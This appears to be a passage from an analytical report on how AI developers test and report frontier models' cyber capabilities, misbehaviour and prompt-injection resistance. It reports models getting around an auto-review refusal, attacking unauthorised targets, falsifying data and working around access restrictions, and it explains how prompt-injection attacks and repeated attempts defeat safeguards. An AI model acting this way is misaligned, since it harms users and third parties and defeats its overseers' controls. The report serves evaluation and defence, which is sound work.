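If S(e) is above the threshold, S* must be too, but if S(e) is below it, S* could be on either side. OpenAI therefore calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests, and reported the better result. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. Reporting the best of several results exaggerates progress in a launch table, but it makes a risk assessment more cautious. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four Critical tests. Those thresholds are approximate, since OpenAI says they are difficult to set and based three of them partly on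 a survey of 14 outside experts.

Low scores need as much checking as high ones. Astra scored 0.0% on a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A fall to zero in a stronger model looks more like a problem with the test than a loss of skill. On ARC-AGI-3, a disappointing score led OpenAI to look for a fault in the harness. A developer has less reason to look for a fault when its model scores low on a danger test, because the low score is good news.

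### The cyber scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch table has five rows of cyber tests. The Fable 5.1 column holds only one score.

| Test | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 869 | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 20 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |
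| SRE-Bench | 262 | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | 12.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | – |

On ExploitBench, a model gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt succeeds completely. Astra's perfect score is weak evidence because the model may have learned about these flaws in training. In one run, it failed to exploit the flaw in the task and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI acknowledges that such contamination may have inflated the result. A reader can't reliably rank the developers from this row, because the gap between Sol and Opus 5 is too small to matter on 41 tasks and Astra's lead may come partly from memory. Ignoring the row would not change the risk conclusion, because OpenAI had more direct evidence.

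ExploitGym also uses known flaws. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol to measure their full ability, but kept a cap on tokens. OpenAI says in a footnote that both models are fast enough for the change to have little impact, but it gives no score with the limit in place and doesn't say whether the Claude models had one.

The Fable score on ExploitGym comes from Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. This makes the comparison fairer, because OpenAI ran its own models without their production safeguards. Astra leads Mythos 5.1 by 12 points, or about 104 tasks, so readers can be fairly confident that Astra ranks first. Sol and Mythos 5.1 are level, so even a small effect from the time limit could put either ahead. Restoring the limit would probably not change Astra's risk rating, which depends on the model's ability to find new flaws.

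OpenAI built the June–August test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. OpenAI calls this score "an artifact" of the limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The table reports the lower score, with the higher one in a footnote. Astra's score is about seven times the lower score and three and a half times the higher one, so the turn limit makes Sol, the older model, look safer and Astra's progress look greater.

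Astra probably leads Sol either way. If each flaw was attempted only once, the remaining 27.5-point gap would be barely statistically significant on 20 tasks, but the scores are consistent with ten attempts per flaw. The row contains no rival models, so readers can't use it to rank developers. OpenAI had rated Sol High and not Critical, and an increase from 5.5% to 11.5% doesn't by itself contradict that rating. But if the policy had set a limit of 10% on this test, the choice of turn limit would have determined whether Sol exceeded it.

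SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2%, all but two, within four. Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. The launch table uses single-attempt scores for both models. Astra leads by more than 30 points whether both get one attempt or four, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would have increased the lead to 43 points.

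The four-attempt scores are more informative about danger, because an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked can keep trying. They also show what kind of failures remain. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four attempts would solve

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 96%

of them. It solved only 68.7%, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. Astra's remaining failures were mostly ones that another try could fix. Moving from one attempt to four therefore strengthens the case for caution about Astra, but doesn't overturn a conclusion that OpenAI had already reached.

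Opus 5's 12.5% on SRE-Bench is much harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say where the score came from or whether Opus 5's safeguards were on. When Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, safeguards intervened in three quarters of the tasks. If something similar happened to Opus 5, the row compares one model's capability with another's refusals, and a reader who ranked the two by danger could badly underestimate Opus 5.

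The row for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in software that runs web pages, lists only OpenAI's models, so it can't be used to rank developers. OpenAI changed the grader after Sol's launch because the public one could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw. The two models' scores differ by 6.3 points, which is too small a gap on 183 tasks to show which model is better without a task-by-task comparison. Neither model's risk rating appears to depend on this result.

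### What settled the Critical rating

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in cybersecurity by what a model can do rather than by a percentage score. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and by September it was confident that Astra had.

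The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra worked at the highest effort and could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Astra would have failed the browser test under a six-hour limit like ExploitGym's.

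The security company Irregular also tested Astra, without public internet access. The system card reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for Critical. OpenAI's more generous setup may be part of the reason, though Irregular's targets may simply have been harder.

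### The September audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Faults in the test software can change scores more than time and turn limits do, and unlike those limits, they can go unnoticed. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They compared each benchmark's original procedure with a standardised one that kept the questions and answers but set common rules for prompts, output length and grading. They found 15 kinds of failure, four of which produced the differences below.

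| Fault | Benchmark and model | With the fault | After changing that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit too short for the paid interface to accept | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Output stops at the first line break | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Grader accepts only an exact match | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Unreadable answers left out of the total | CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

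In the first case, every request to GPT-5.4 failed, but the grader took letters in the error messages for answers and marked a few correct. A risk assessor who trusted the score would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about security. In the last case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. That is 100% of its readable answers but 0.2% of all questions, and neither figure describes its ability well. It scored 70.9% under the full standardised procedure.

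Nine of the ten models also moved by at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose by as many as seven. The correlation between the original and standardised rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.03 on SecEval, −0.47 on a set of 100 security questions from MMLU, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. On the MMLU questions, all four models built for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, shifts of three or more places nearly always kept the same direction, so chance in the selection of questions doesn't explain them.

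The standardised scores aren't necessarily the true ones. Berriche and colleagues used a language model to read and grade answers, but they say other rules are defensible. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it wrote its answers and 86.6% when the tester compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 did better with written answers, scoring 85.9% compared with 59.2%. A developer could justify either rule and pick the one that gave the result it wanted.

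The audit mostly covers questions about security knowledge and analysis. It doesn't test models on attacking software, so it can't show that ExploitGym or SRE-Bench has similar faults. It does show that testers should read a sample of a model's outputs before treating a low score as reassuring.

### When generous settings are right

Critics and defenders of generous test settings are often answering different questions. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should give it plenty of time, good tools and several attempts, because real attackers don't have to stop after 300 turns and a weak test can't establish that a model is safe. Removing ExploitGym's time limit was a sound choice for making that decision.

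The same choice can mislead readers who compare developers if it helps only some models, so a table should also give the score under the benchmark's normal limit. STREAM already calls for results under other conditions in chemical and biological tests, and reports on cyber tests should include them too.

Even a risk assessment can be too generous to a model. Extra attempts bring out ability that the model has, but contamination and faulty grading can make it appear to have ability it lacks. Gemma-4's 100%, for example, would be a poor reason to restrict a model. Cost also matters, because a lone attacker may not be able to pay for 64 agents working for days. The system card plots ExploitGym results against the number of tokens used, which helps readers judge what a less wealthy attacker could do. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming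 equal prices per token. That fall in cost could matter more for misuse than a few extra points at maximum effort.

Even a generous test does not give a true upper bound on what a model can do. Counting refusals as correct answers allows for questions the model declined to answer, but not for a better harness that nobody has built yet. Developers need to keep test scores some margin below the threshold, especially when they set the threshold themselves.

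### What outside testers can see and publish

Strong elicitation requires access that ordinary customers don't have. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on METR's scoring choices. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the test before publication.

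SecureBio tested Astra's biological capabilities with OpenAI's production filters off. Astra scored 57.8% on virology troubleshooting, excluding questions it refused, which is between OpenAI's two scores of 55.8% and 63.1%. All three scores are far above the 31% threshold, so the treatment of refusals did not change the conclusion on this test.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in a more restrictive setting, where it could not write out any reasoning. According to the system card, the results suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. A developer seeking a high score would be unlikely to turn reasoning off, but doing so here shows how much a model could do that a monitor reading its reasoning would miss.

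Testers who see only the finished model can miss problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need access similar to an employee's because some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses internally before release. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host outside assessors in autumn 2026, on different terms.

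| Assessor and host | Staff and duration | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic may require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | May publicly explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | May publish, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |

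Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

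OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication in the principles it set out in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential its right to describe the conditions of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an on-site review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

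Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are about alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may do little to check whether OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests bring out a model's full ability.

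METR's first reports from Anthropic show what close access can add, even with heavy redactions. They concern a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than safety work can follow. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 can determine whether a company reports that it has crossed a threshold, even though the difference is meaningless as a measurement.

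METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had said that it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. The November reports gave the public a second opinion on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but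 not enough evidence to check that opinion.

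## Tests of misbehaviour and resistance to attack

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Developers also test whether a model misbehaves when its user wants nothing harmful, for example by deleting the wrong files, making false claims about its work, or following a stranger's instructions hidden in an email. They usually report the share of runs that went wrong, so a lower score is better.

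As with tests of dangerous capability, a developer can benefit from a weak test, which here means one with few attempts, a weak attacker and protections left switched on. These protections may include filtering what the model reads, having a second model check its actions, or asking the user's permission before a purchase, and each can lower the failure rate considerably. Many of the tests are also private to one developer, so nobody else can repeat them.

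A model that refuses every task never misbehaves, so readers also need to know how much work each model finished. Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which makes a low rate of misbehaviour weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

### OpenAI's computer-use comparison

The launch page for GPT-6 Astra has six rows of alignment tests, and only one includes another company's models. For that row, OpenAI gave models computer-use tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour. Its system card describes tests of this kind, in which the model works in email, sales and project-management software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make it easy to leak data or buy something without approval, but every task can be finished safely.

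The first two rows below come from the launch page and the last two from the system card.

| Share of runs with a bad outcome | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic harness, protections off | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| With Auto-review | 1.8% | 4.3% | – | – |
| Without confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% | – | – |
| With confirmation policy | 3.0% | 8.0% | – | – |

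For the comparison with Claude, OpenAI switched off two safeguards that its customers normally have. One is auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands and can block them. The other is the confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI ran every model in a simple harness built on the computer-use tools that both companies offer to paying developers.

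This was a fair choice. If OpenAI had compared Sol with Auto-review to the Claude models without protections, its older model would have looked misleadingly safer than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. But the blank cells leave customers without the comparison they most need, between the products as people use them. Anthropic's products have their own protections, including a classifier that blocks risky actions.

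OpenAI lists several caveats in a footnote. Its Codex product has a more complex setup, which can change a model's error rate even before any protections apply. The companies' own safeguards and computer tools still differed in the test. Codex users never encounter the version without confirmations, which exists only for research.

The test setup also affects how large OpenAI's progress looks. Sol's rate is nine times Astra's on the launch page, five and a half times in the system card's test without protections, and less than three times with either protection. The confirmation policy helped Sol most with unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra had less room to improve, and its rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

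### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check little about the 2.4% because OpenAI has not released the tasks or said how many there were. If each model attempted each task once, about 85 tasks would be enough to make Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 statistically significant, but the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would need about 1,800. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks each model completed, so readers can't tell whether Astra did the work safely or stopped early more often.

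How OpenAI chose the tasks could matter even more. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from the tasks that the first model failed, that model will look much worse than the second, although they are equally safe. OpenAI doesn't say whether any model's failures guided its selection. It acknowledges this effect for a different test, where it expected older GPT models to do badly because the prompts had been written to defeat them.

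The gap between the two models was smaller on ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 0.135% of Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's, so Astra's rate was about half of Sol's, compared with a ninth in the other test. The other test used office work instead of coding tasks, which could account for some of the difference.

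The rule for counting failures can also change a result by a large factor. In one test, a model continues a task just after Auto-review has refused an action. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, but exploited a gap in the protection in only 0.3%. The launch table gives Sol 0.29% on an "internal circumvention benchmark", which appears to be the narrower count. Astra scored zero under both rules, so the narrower count makes its improvement over Sol look smaller.

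Another test gives models very hard hacking problems and includes an easier target that they have no permission to attack. Sol attacked it 48.2% of the time according to the launch table, 55.4% at maximum effort according to the system card, and 59.6% in an updated version of the test. OpenAI's rule is to report the maximum at any effort, which could mean either the lowest rate or the highest on a test where lower is better. If the first two figures come from the same version of the test, 48.2% can't be the highest rate.

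Astra never attacked the planted target. But the UK AI Security Institute found similar misbehaviour when it gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. A developer could report 12% or 0.4% for the same model, depending on one part of the prompt.

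Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. Apollo Research saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

These outside results support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they don't test Astra's lead over Claude. OpenAI published them along with a test of its own that is not in the launch table. In that test, Astra worked around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

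In Anthropic's automated audit, which simulates many kinds of situation, the model behind Fable 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, whereas Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Opus 5 in OpenAI's test. Both companies found a clear improvement over the previous Fable model, whose rate in OpenAI's test was 18.3%.

### When the two companies tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published results that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual errors, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors. It is hard to rank models by failure rate alone, because the ranking depends on whether a wrong answer is considered worse than no answer.

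OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. But when companies exchange tests, neither can show only the tests it expects to win, as it can in a launch table. OpenAI's 2026 computer-use comparison ran Claude on OpenAI's test, but the launch page has no result for Astra on a test designed by Anthropic.

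### Why the number of attempts matters

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a model summarising a user's inbox might find a hidden instruction to forward private messages. The attacker can send the same email to thousands of people or keep changing the wording, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is a poor measure of the risk.

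If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. This is the same calculation as pass@k, except that a success counts against the model.

Some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others, so repeated attempts are not independent. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts would break 63% of them. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, in which case extra attempts would add nothing. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of repeated attempts.

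Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports results at three numbers of attempts on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5's measured rate was 0.6% after one attempt and 6.5% after 15, about eleven times as high. It would have reached 8.6% if the attempts had been independent.

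Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker makes repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a developer that published only the coding result could have claimed a perfect score.

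The failure rate also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. In September, Fable 5.1 faced 200 attack attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in different scenarios, so the failure rate was 0.07% by attempt and 14% by scenario. Anthropic reports both figures.

### Attackers and protections

Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from failed attacks and tries again. The September system card gives results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The last column shows results with added probes, which inspect what the model's tools return before the model acts on it.

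| Share of attempts that succeeded | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

*All models had reasoning switched on.*

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 ranks first without probes, and adding them puts Fable 5.1 first. Anthropic could have used this one set of scenarios to support several rankings, and it published the figures behind all of them. It also plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test, which will make its future results look worse.

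These rates are higher than most customers should expect. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, although against earlier Claude models. A real attacker also rarely gets 200 unnoticed attempts at a known target.

Fable 5.1's figures also depend heavily on an older model because, as in the capability tests, Fable 5.1's safeguards redirect some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, they redirected about 64% of requests, which accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, but the safeguards chose which ones it received. The 56.87% figure is therefore a poor measure of the new model, although it fairly measures the service without probes.

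Testers can also mislabel a setting by accident. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic system cards had used reasoning, because it had become the default in Anthropic's interface. Anthropic corrected the settings and disclosed the mistake.

### A shared tester, reported in three ways

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing developers have to a common test of prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the public competition it grew out of. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes helped design the competition.

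| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan result | 1.0% at 15 attempts | 8.5% at 15 attempts | "Significant leap", with no rate in the text |
| Compared with | Older Claude models and rivals | GPT-5.6 Sol (27.0%) | Earlier Gemini models |
| Protections in that test | General safeguards on, injection probes off | "Safeguards-enabled" version | Not stated |
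| Other injection tests | Shade; attacks by professional testers | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | None described |

The 1.0% and 8.5% figures are more comparable than most from two developers' documents. Both cover attacks from the first half of 2026, 1,804 in Anthropic's set and 1,810 in OpenAI's. Protections differed, but Anthropic switched off its defences specific to injection, so they can't explain Claude's lead. Handing requests to Opus 4.8 doesn't explain it either, because attacks on this benchmark succeeded about as rarely against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant to these attacks than Astra, though neither company published the two results side by side. Anthropic's system card came out two days before Astra did.

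Scores are harder to compare over time. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, its report covered nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, so the June record can't be compared directly with the new scores. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked in the recent contests, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer but removes some older models from the chart.

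OpenAI's internal test measures the share of attacks that a model resists. This rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may have learned to resist the kinds of attack it produces. Anthropic's Shade test has the opposite bias because the attacker practised on the test scenarios, so comparing OpenAI's 0.21% with Anthropic's 56.87% would be meaningless.

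In its launch post for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google cites Gray Swan and claims a leap but gives no figures. Google DeepMind's model card reports other safety tests only as changes from the previous model. Violations in languages other than English rose by 5.4 percentage points, but without the starting rate, readers can't judge the relative size of the increase, which could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 40% to 45.4%. Google says its reviewers found that most of the flagged answers were false alarms or not serious. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than Flash's card and has sections on independent testing and on safeguards that act while the model runs.

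OpenAI and Anthropic have come to share some good practices for reporting resistance to attack. Both report how attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts, both show some results with protections on and off, and both use Gray Swan. They agree much less on how to test for misbehaviour without an attacker, and each mostly reports private tests that it designed. This makes the companies harder to compare than a difference in any one setting does, because a test of unauthorised purchases wouldn't be comparable with an audit of lying even if both companies disclosed all their settings.

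Comparisons that include rivals also tend to favour the company that published them. OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with Claude on computer use, where Astra wins, but has no row for prompt injection, where Claude does better. Anthropic shows rivals on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Claude wins. Neither choice proves that the company hid a bad result. An outside organisation could settle much of the doubt by running a private set of computer-use tasks on all the companies' models, once with protections off and once in each company's own product. It would need to publish the completion rate beside the failure rate.
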